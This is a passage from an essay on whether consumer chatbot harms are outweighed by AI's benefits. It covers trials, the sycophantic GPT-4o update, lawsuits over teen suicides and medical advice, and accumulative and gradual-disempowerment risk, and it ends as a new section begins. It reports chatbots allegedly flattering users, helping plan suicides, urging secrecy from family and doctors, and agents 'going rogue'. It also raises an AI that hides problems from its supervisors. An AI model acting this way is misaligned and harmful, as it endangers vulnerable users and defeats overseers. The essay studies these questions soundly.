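A doubling of deaths would be a catastrophe, and smaller increases are much harder to detect. To find a 10% rise, a trial would need about 18 million people in each group. A trial of people at high risk could be smaller. If 1% of them would ordinarily die within a year, about 2,300 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling. But no ethics committee would let researchers watch those people die without intervening, and if the researchers intervened, they would no longer be measuring what a chatbot does to someone who is alone with it.

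Averages can hide serious harm even when the outcome is common. Suppose a chatbot made 1% of its users one standard deviation (SD) lonelier and had no effect on anyone else. Average loneliness would rise by only 0.01 SD, a tenth of the effect that Zhao and colleagues detected. Trials are better at ruling out large effects on typical users than at finding severe effects on a few, and OpenAI's estimates suggest that only a fraction of a percent of users show signs of crisis in a given week.

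Most trials are also too short to detect harm that develops over years. Longer-run evidence often comes from studies without randomisation. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) reports on one such study of 26,000 Chinese students, in which using AI homework tools was associated with exam scores about 20% lower. Students who were already falling behind may have been more likely to use the tools.

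Developers could run much larger trials than universities can. Two groups of 260,000 people would make up less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI could give a new safeguard to a random half of users a few weeks before the rest and compare how often each group shows signs of distress. The company would still struggle to count deaths, but it would learn more than it can by comparing conversations before and after an update.

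### How much depends on design and supervision

The best evidence on whether a harm is avoidable comes from trials that compare two versions of the same chatbot. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues assigned nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students to one of two maths tutors built on GPT-4, or to no AI. One tutor answered whatever students asked, and the other gave hints that teachers had helped write.

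Students with the unrestricted tutor solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly, and their exam scores were about the same as those of students without AI. The researchers therefore removed the harm to learning while keeping the model and its help with practice, but the safer tutor did not raise exam scores.

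How students practise with an AI tutor also matters. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on maths practice. The most encouraging results on a delayed test came from combining AI help with a rule that students keep practising until they had answered three questions in a row correctly. The gains from the combination were only marginally significant, and the rule alone did not improve scores on that test.

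Sycophancy is a harder problem because people like it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people in total. In a three-week experiment, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives and almost as willing to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. Given a choice of styles, most participants preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. A developer can make its chatbot less sycophantic, as Anthropic did with Claude, but it may lose customers to a rival that does not.

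Teachers planned the lessons in the Sierra Leone trial and researchers monitored Therabot's patients, but someone who uses ChatGPT alone has neither kind of supervision. The benefits in those trials are therefore evidence for supervised products, and a company cannot cite them to excuse harm done by an unsupervised one. Supervision costs money, but much of the help that worked best was fairly cheap, such as a rule that a tutor should offer hints before answers.

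The small increase in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues measured may be harder to prevent through better design than the damage to learning, which looks largely avoidable. If people see less of each other because a chatbot answers questions they used to ask friends and colleagues, the convenience that makes the chatbot useful also causes the loneliness. Zhao and colleagues recommend assistants that encourage contact between people, but they did not test one. Until someone does, loneliness is the harm in these trials that seems most likely to come with any good chatbot.

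## Deaths and injuries described in lawsuits

Trials are too small to detect an effect on suicide, so most of what the public knows about deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits. Like a case report in medicine, a lawsuit can describe what happened to one person in far more detail than a survey, but lawyers write it to win the case. Nearly everything in the suits against OpenAI is still an allegation. The company has admitted a few facts, and the rulings so far concern preliminary questions, such as whether a case may go ahead.

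### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. According to the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by late autumn. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep the plans hidden.

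The Raines blame deliberate design choices rather than a malfunction. They say OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to make people emotionally dependent on it by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy, flattering them and encouraging them to keep talking.

They also point to two changes in the model's instructions. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o came out, OpenAI allegedly told it to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to change the subject or end the conversation. In February 2025 the company allegedly removed suicide from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, and ten times as many of his messages mentioned self-harm. The complaint attributes this increase to the February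 change, though a teenager whose condition was getting worse would probably have written more anyway.

The allegation about monitoring is harder to explain away. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's own moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence, according to a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Such systems make mistakes, but not this many. If one wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless messages, a user who sent 300 messages a day for 100 days would get only about 30 false flags.

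OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Carrier Management, 2025). It said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted his chats selectively, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It added in December that the family wanted to keep only some of them sealed.

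Both accounts could be accurate, in which case ChatGPT referred Adam to help about once for every four messages that OpenAI's system flagged. A referral may do little good if the chatbot then discusses the plan.

According to TechSpot, OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, citing terms of service that forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. This defence is weaker, because people in a crisis are unlikely to consult the terms, and if OpenAI gave its model instructions for such conversations, it must have expected them. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that the company was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was "programmed to act".

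Soon after the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted that some of its safeguards might not work in longer conversations, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. The admission was about the product in general, not Adam, but he was the kind of heavy user it described.

In February 2026, an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined the Raines' suit with 11 others, despite the Raines' objection, and paused them all until the courts assigned a judge to manage the group.

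### Later suits by users and families

By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). It will probably grow further. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July to expect 50 or more suits, and that the litigation could last for years.

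One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He had used ChatGPT since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and persuaded him that a person of his character was bound to suffer. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. When Mathias asked whether he should kill himself, ChatGPT allegedly did not end the conversation or alert anyone. It also allegedly helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

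The family's lawyers say that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If so, OpenAI could not easily repeat the defence it used against the Raines, that the danger existed before the chatbot was used. But parents and police can miss a teenager's distress, so their not knowing of a cause is fairly weak evidence that there was none.

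Mathias died about six months after OpenAI announced that it had greatly reduced bad responses in conversations about suicide. One death does not contradict a fall in the average rate of bad responses, but if the allegations are true, serious failures remained after the update.

Mathias's father, Charbel Habib, said in a statement published by Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing the family, that AI will help cure cancer and make people more productive, but "none of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old". He accepts that AI will bring benefits and rejects only the claim that people must put up with harm to get them. An opponent could answer that teenagers already benefit from chatbots, and both Adam and Mathias first used ChatGPT for school. Keeping teenagers off chatbots would therefore mean losing some benefits, though mostly help with homework rather than cures.

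Other suits concern medical advice. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon, had controlled her epilepsy with medication for years. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure drug and told her to hide this from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). She later died. In another suit, a Florida pastor says that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, as Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports.

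Causation is partly easier to establish in the Wan case than in the suicides. Stopping seizure medication can be fatal, so if she followed the plan and died of a seizure, medical evidence could link her death to the plan. The family would still have to show that she wouldn't have stopped without ChatGPT's help.

### Suits by bystanders and by states

Some of the people suing never used the chatbot. In September 2026, 30 people who were present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI and Altman, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The families of seven other victims had sued in April, alleging that the company failed to warn the police about the suspected attacker. OpenAI can't accuse these victims of misusing its product. The safeguard they wanted, a report to the police, differs from the ones the Raines wanted.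 If OpenAI set the threshold for reporting too low, it could expose many harmless users to police attention.

A federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause claims over a murder-suicide while a similar case went through a state court, Courthouse News reported in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. The ruling was procedural and did not address who was at fault.

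On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and weakened their critical thinking, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

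Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on October 14, and Oregon in November. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states that sued in October mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming, especially to parents, that its products were safe. The states cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app, guardrails that users could easily get around, and safety testing that whistleblowers considered inadequate. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

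To win on deception, a state generally has to show that the company's statements were misleading but, unlike the families, does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. A victory for the states would therefore be little evidence of how many people the chatbot harmed. The eight state suits are also not eight independent investigations, because the states share outside lawyers and large parts of the text are identical.

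### Character.AI

Litigation over chatbot deaths began with Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to AI-generated characters that imitate human personalities. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, she alleged that he had become addicted to the app and that his mental health had declined sharply, and he died less than a year after he began using it. Other families sued later, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado.

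In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* welcomed the decision as recognizing her right to sue the companies. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling was not a finding that Character.AI had caused the boy's death.

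The judge held that Character.AI was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. This matters because someone who sues over a defective product under strict liability does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but courts have usually treated software as a service, to which this rule doesn't apply. The judge was also not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service, and the California court does not have to follow the Florida ruling.

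No jury weighed the evidence about the boy's death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others without publishing the terms. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so outsiders can infer very little about what caused the death from a settlement with secret terms.

By then Character.AI had changed its product. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month, and limit those chats to two hours a day until then. Adults kept access, so the company could restrict the group it considered most at risk without withdrawing the product, but an age limit works only if the company can tell which users are under 18.

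Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company said that the service would keep running under a buyer and that the accounts and data of under-18s would not transfer. Besides losing its teenage users, Character.AI had faced years of lawsuits and competition from much richer companies, so we can't tell how much that loss contributed to the bankruptcy. This uncertainty weakens the argument a defender of light regulation might make that the bankruptcy shows safeguards can ruin a company.

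### What a single case can establish

A chatbot caused a suicide if the person would not have died then without it, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If OpenAI's account is correct, Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT and was already at risk, but most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide. His earlier risk and ChatGPT could both have been causes of his death.

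Epidemiologists sometimes approach the problem through groups. If a certain kind of conversation multiplies the risk of suicide by R, the share of deaths among people exposed to it that would not otherwise have happened is

(R − 1)/R

If such conversations doubled the risk, the share would be half. It would be about 17% (0.2/1.2) if they raised the risk by 20%, and 80% if they made it five times as high. Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which corresponds roughly to a doubling of the risk when nothing else is known about the person. Nobody knows the relative risk for any kind of chatbot conversation, so a jury will have to rely on the details of each case.

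Chat logs are unusually detailed evidence because they show what the person asked, what the chatbot answered and whether a safeguard worked. A doctor who suspects that a drug caused a death seldom has such a minute-by-minute record. A complete log can establish that ChatGPT gave dangerous information or discouraged someone from seeking help. It is weaker evidence of what the person was thinking, and it omits everything that happened offline.

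Case reports have sometimes been enough to expose a dangerous product. Doctors recognised around 1961 that the drug thalidomide caused severe limb defects in babies, largely because such defects were otherwise extremely rare. Suicide is far more common, and ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide soon after a conversation even if the chatbot were harmless. The timing of a death is therefore weak evidence by itself that ChatGPT contributed to it, and the rest of the evidence has to come from the content of the conversation.

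For the same reason, nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the lawsuits. Dividing 33 suits by ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would give a tiny number with no clear meaning. Some of the suits may fail, and some describe psychosis or other injuries rather than deaths. But many families may never read a dead relative's chats, and others will not want to sue. Lawyers and journalists also prefer cases with shocking transcripts and sympathetic victims. The expected rise from about two dozen suits to more than 50 could reflect more harm, but publicity and active law firms would produce the same rise.

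The lawsuits also leave out people whom chatbots have helped, since someone who calls a crisis line at ChatGPT's suggestion has no reason to sue. The lawsuits could still show that a company failed to take a simple precaution, which would be a fault even if its product saved lives on balance.

### Whether OpenAI could have avoided the harm

In January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns a rival chatbot and was suing OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit, told people not to use ChatGPT and linked to an article that connected it with nine deaths. Altman replied that Musk sometimes complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive and now called it too relaxed. He wrote that almost a billion people used it and that "some of them may be in very fragile mental states". He added that the guardrails must still let everyone benefit. TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* takes its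 title from his reply.

This is a better argument than his later remark that the world should accept some bad things, because it is about how adding a safeguard affects other users. It also has support outside the company. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and professor of public health at Brown University, told Fortune in 2025 that he would not want cautious lawyers to make chatbots refuse every question containing the word suicide. A lonely person who gets only a refusal may not ask anyone else. The rule that OpenAI allegedly dropped in 2024 required such refusals, so dropping it wasn't obviously wrong. But Mehrotra also said that he has a duty as a doctor to intervene when a patient is at high risk, and that chatbots have no such duty.

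The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI could have prevented the harm and chose not to. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines say that the company blocked requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. The comparison is a little unfair, since a request for song lyrics is easier to recognise than a person's intentions, but OpenAI's system had allegedly detected the danger in Adam's case hundreds of times.

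Altman's trade-off is real for some safeguards but slight for others. If a chatbot ends every conversation about suicide, it abandons people who want to talk. Alerting a parent can protect a child, but it can also stop teenagers from confiding in the chatbot, and it could put a child with an abusive parent in danger. Ordinary users seem to lose much less when a chatbot refuses to help a suicidal person carry out a plan, or stops encouraging that person to hide it. A few novelists and researchers might have to look elsewhere for information. Telling a patient with epilepsy to consult a doctor before stopping medication would inconvenience even fewer people.

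OpenAI announced parental controls and distress alerts soon after the Raines sued. It could evidently have built similar features earlier, though the alerts' later failures in outside tests suggest that reliable ones are harder to build. The company may also have learned from cases like Adam's what it needed to fix, but it could have known before any death that some users are suicidal.

If the California court treats ChatGPT as a product, a jury may have to make a very similar comparison. Under the state supreme court's 1978 decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, plaintiffs can win by showing that a product's design caused an injury, unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors may consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and its drawbacks for users would have been. They would compare ChatGPT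 with a safer version of ChatGPT, and a future system's cure for cancer would not count in favour of the existing design.

This test is harder to apply to language models because no programmer writes their individual replies, and even their makers cannot fully explain why a model produces certain words. National Law Review suggests that language models may therefore not fit the usual analysis of design defects. But people at OpenAI wrote the model's instructions and decided what should happen when the monitoring system raised a flag. Before a trial, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents about those decisions, which may show whether the company considered a safer version and what it expected to lose by releasing that version.

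## Whether small harms accumulate into large ones

People who call chatbot harms small often compare a single bad answer, or even a single death, with a cure for cancer. Critics object that this counts the harms one at a time, and that they could become large in three ways. They could add up across a billion users. They could erode the skills, trust and institutions that people will need to handle later AI. They could also be early warnings of larger ones, if the faults behind them reappear in stronger systems.

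### Addition

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. In it, he worries about AI mistakes that are "individually small, but in aggregate massive". He expects companies to guard against a single failure that costs billions, but finds it entirely plausible that AI could spread a billion dollars of harm across a few hundred million people. One of his examples is software that wrongly rejects tenants and job applicants, who often cannot find out why.

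A harm can be large in total but too small per person to show up in lawsuits or experiments. A billion-dollar loss spread over 300 million people is about $3.30 each, and nobody sues over $3.30. An experiment would probably miss a loss that small too. To detect an average loss of 0.01 standard deviations, a simple experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group.

But benefits add up too. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the average American user valued chatbots at $124.50 a month, or nearly $1,500 a year, so a loss of $3.30 per person would be small by comparison. The ratio of benefit to harm is the same for a billion users as for one average user. Comparing one death with all the future benefits of AI is a mistake because it leaves out the other harms, but adding up the harms gives no reason to think that they exceed the total benefits.

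### Erosion

Most writers on existential risk have a sudden disaster in mind. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligent system abruptly causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The paper contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The trigger may be fairly modest. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which many tiny emissions add up to a large total.

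She imagines the world in 2040. Convincing fakes have destroyed trust in the news, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people riot because they no longer trust any source of information. Governments facing crises at home cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

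In this scenario, consumer chatbots might add to the manipulation and distrust, but cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses cause most of the damage. Someone who finds the scenario plausible still needs a separate reason to think that chatbot harms make it more likely.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly Covid disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, so the example also supports the objection.

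Slow losses are easy to underestimate. Suppose a society's capacity to cope with crises shrinks by 3% a year. After 20 years, 54% of it is left (0.97^20), although no single year's loss looked alarming. If the society needs 60% to survive a serious crisis, it will seem safe for 16 years and drop below 60% in the 17th. The 3% rate is invented, and none of the research on chatbots provides a real one.

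The example also leaves out recovery. If people regained 12% of the lost capacity each year, capacity would level off at 80% of its original level. If they regained only 1%, it would fall towards 25%. The dispute over accumulation is largely about how fast societies repair the damage compared with how fast AI causes it.

Erosion could change the overall comparison much more than addition does, because it could lower the chance that transformative AI goes well. In the earlier example of a safeguard, the expected loss from a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of transformative AI was ten times as large as all the direct harm of chatbots. The same arithmetic applies if the harms lower the chance of a good outcome. Defenders of wide release who accept this arithmetic for safeguards have to accept it here too, and both arguments depend on evidence that the chance really changes.

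### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power gradually, without a sudden collapse. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more importantly because these institutions have always needed people. Companies need workers, and about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

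If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will have reason to replace people, and those that refuse will lose ground. This can happen without any AI rebelling. The obvious remedies may only move the problem. A government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little say over the economy or the law, and an extreme one, in which AI systems outcompete people for land and energy and people struggle to meet basic needs.

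The closest existing parallel is a state that lives on oil revenue rather than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such states can take less notice of their citizens. The parallel is evidence but not decisive, because Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy. Norway already had strong institutions when it found the oil, so its history is also a reason to worry about anything that weakens institutions before advanced AI arrives.

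The main cause of disempowerment would be AI that outperforms people at most work, which is also the expected source of the cures and the growth. An age check on ChatGPT would not prevent disempowerment. It is therefore mostly a possible harm of transformative AI rather than of today's chatbots, and should be counted in the estimate of transformative AI's net benefit.

Chatbots contribute to the accumulation of harm mainly through their effect on culture. Kulveit and colleagues note that societies took decades to develop "antibodies" against spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media. They fear that AI companions and personalised propaganda will spread faster than people can learn to handle them.

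### Early warnings

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often like to hear that they are right, and together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in the company's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It first explained publicly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback"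 (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*).

The episode could be a warning about much stronger systems because the fault came from the training method. A developer who rewards a system for pleasing people will get a system that pleases people, whether or not its answers are good. The chatbot produced flattery that many users could recognise, but an AI trained the same way to write safety reports might satisfy its supervisor while hiding problems the supervisor never notices. In a related argument, Carlini places present harms and human extinction on a single spectrum, where the main difference is how capable the systems are.

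OpenAI has also had trouble with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under the company's new disclosure policy. OpenAI promised to track such behaviour more closely (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*). In October it disclosed four more cases, including two it classed as critical but did not discover or disclose until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

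These cases are evidence that OpenAI has not solved unwanted behaviour in more capable systems. They are weaker evidence that chatbot faults predict agent faults, because establishing that would require tracing a particular fault from a chatbot to an agent and finding the same cause in both. We also cannot infer a trend from the number of cases, because any company that starts to publish its incidents will appear to have more of them.

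### What researchers have measured

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots weaken people's control over their own lives. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. They estimated that one conversation in 1,300 has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

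Claude's severity ratings, on a four-level scale, were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. This test is lenient, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

The researchers also found signs of actual harm. Some users ended relationships or sent angry messages because of false beliefs that Claude had confirmed. Others sent messages Claude had drafted to romantic partners or relatives and regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

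Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for these harms increased, most sharply around June 2025. It also increased within high-risk subjects such as relationships, so a shift in what users discussed cannot fully explain the increase. But people who rate conversations are not typical users. If Claude made fewer simple mistakes as it improved, users would have complained about fewer of them, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample even if they were no more harmful than before. Signs of actual harm rose in the summer and then fell.

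This study cannot show whether harm accumulates in a person, because the researchers examined each conversation separately. They argue that the effects compound, since someone who acts on a false belief ends up in a situation shaped by that belief. This is plausible, but testing it would require records of the same people over time.

The finding about ratings is firmer. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with potential for these harms than to the average conversation, much as users had liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. Developers therefore cannot rely on user ratings to detect this kind of harm.

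*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) proposes a longer chain of causes. A chatbot usually gives one confident answer instead of a list of sources, so people treat it as an authority and use their own judgement less. Employers come to expect everyone to use chatbots, investors spend heavily on the infrastructure behind them, and alternatives become harder to find. People then rely on chatbots even more and lose skills, while wealth and power pass to a few companies.

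Ghosh and colleagues assembled this chain from other people's research and did not test it as a whole. They cite evidence for some links, such as a fall in freelance hiring for writing and visual work after ChatGPT's release, but there is much less evidence for their suggestion that the effects on individuals are probably irreversible. The multiplication that weakened Amodei's forecast also applies here. If the chain has five links and each has an 80% chance of being real, the chance that all five are real is only 33%. Individual harms in the chain could still happen without the rest.

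Not every lost skill is a harm. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which hardly matters to someone with GPS. Losing the ability to judge an argument would be much worse, because people need it to notice when an AI is wrong.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term Measurements* that research on slow effects is scarce because trials are short and companies hold most of the records. Researchers can simulate users with AI, but the simulated users behave less realistically over time and cannot reveal kinds of harm absent from the training data.

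Mitchell and colleagues give an example of what short studies miss. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be exploring the subject. One mention in each of ten weekly conversations may point to a serious problem, but a safety test that covers one conversation at a time would find only a single mention.

The table below separates the steps that researchers have measured from those that remain conjecture.

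| Step in the argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Some conversations distort beliefs or decisions | Claude conversations studied by Sharma and colleagues | Measured, but only within single conversations |
| Users approve of such conversations | Ratings in the same study | Measured |
| Rewarding approval makes a chatbot flatter people | The GPT-4o update | One case, with the cause diagnosed by OpenAI |
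| Unrestricted AI help weakens learning | Bastani and colleagues' trial in Turkey | Measured, and avoidable through design |
| Harm to a person grows over years of use | No long-term study | Conjecture |
| Harm to individuals weakens institutions | Historical parallels | Conjecture |
| Weakened institutions collapse or escape human control | Scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues | Conjecture |
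| Chatbot faults return in stronger systems | Similar training methods and the agent incidents | Plausible but untested |

### Why the harms might not accumulate

Societies may adapt to small harms. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. depict a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He argues that their accounts include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that reduces them. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through. In practice, people who dislike what a technology is doing to them organise against it or refuse to use it.

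The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Still, recent events give Jedlička some support. Within about two years of the first lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot, filed in October 2024, Character.AI had ended open-ended chats for minors, OpenAI had added parental controls and ten US states had sued OpenAI.

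However, opposition does not guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička himself expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

Developers also fix faults. OpenAI replaced the flattering update within five days, then promised to test new models for sycophancy and to block a release over similar problems. Anthropic later reported that it had halved sycophancy in relationship advice between two versions of Claude. If developers correct faults faster than they introduce new ones, the harms need not build up.

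But the quick repair of GPT-4o was only partial. OpenAI restored the previous version. Adam Raine, who died two weeks before the update, had probably been using that version, and his parents say that GPT-4o flattered him too. The April update was also unusually easy to catch because the change was sudden. If ChatGPT had become slightly more flattering every month, there might never have been an outcry.

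Some small failures may prevent larger ones. Flying became very safe partly because investigators study minor incidents and regulators make airlines fix the causes. Similarly, an embarrassing chatbot failure could lead the chatbot's maker to remove a fault before it reaches a system that runs a power grid. If so, early warnings are a benefit of releasing chatbots as well as a sign of danger.

Aviation depends on prompt reporting and on regulators who can ground an aircraft, and AI lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two critical incidents. Warnings also have to be acted on, and OpenAI released the GPT-4o update even though its own testers had sensed that something was wrong.

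### Data that could settle the question

If chatbots erode people's abilities, users should fall further behind otherwise similar non-users every year and stay behind after they stop using chatbots. If people adapt instead, the gap should shrink as they learn when to trust a chatbot, or close soon after they stop using one.

Researchers would need to follow the same people for several years and measure how well they reason without AI, how often they see other people and whether they can tell true claims from false ones. They could not realistically keep a random group away from chatbots for that long, but they could randomly assign a smaller change, such as a chatbot that flatters users less, and see whether its effect grows over time.

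The length of the study matters more than its size. If a chatbot's flattering style lowered people's reasoning scores by 0.05 SD a year, the loss after four weeks would be about 0.004 SD, too small for any affordable trial to detect. After five years it would be 0.25 SD, which a trial could detect with about 250 people in each group, provided they stayed in the study. Mitchell and colleagues note that some users donate their chats, which gives researchers without access to a developer's records another source of data.

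For whole societies, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much popular culture people still create themselves. Their argument would gain support if these measures showed human influence falling steadily despite attempts to protect it, while Jedlička's would gain support if laws or public pressure reversed the fall. Researchers could compare countries that adopt AI at different speeds, although such countries also differ in many other ways. They can't test for the final collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario before it happens, so they have to look for evidence of the steps that would lead to it.

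The early-warning argument would be the quickest to test. Before each release, developers could publish a list of known chatbot faults, predict which would reappear in the new system and later report the results. They could also publish how long each fault went unnoticed and how long it took to fix. If those times kept falling as systems became more capable, that would be good reason to expect that developers can keep up with new faults.

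## Whether releasing chatbots now brings the benefits closer

Even if transformative AI turns out as well as Amodei hopes, its benefits justify the harms of today's chatbots only if releasing chatbots helps bring those benefits about. Defenders of wide release say it does, because chatbots earn money for research, show developers what goes wrong, give society time to adapt and keep careful developers ahead of careless ones.

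Even if all four effects are real, only the part that a safeguard would take away counts against it.

### Money for research

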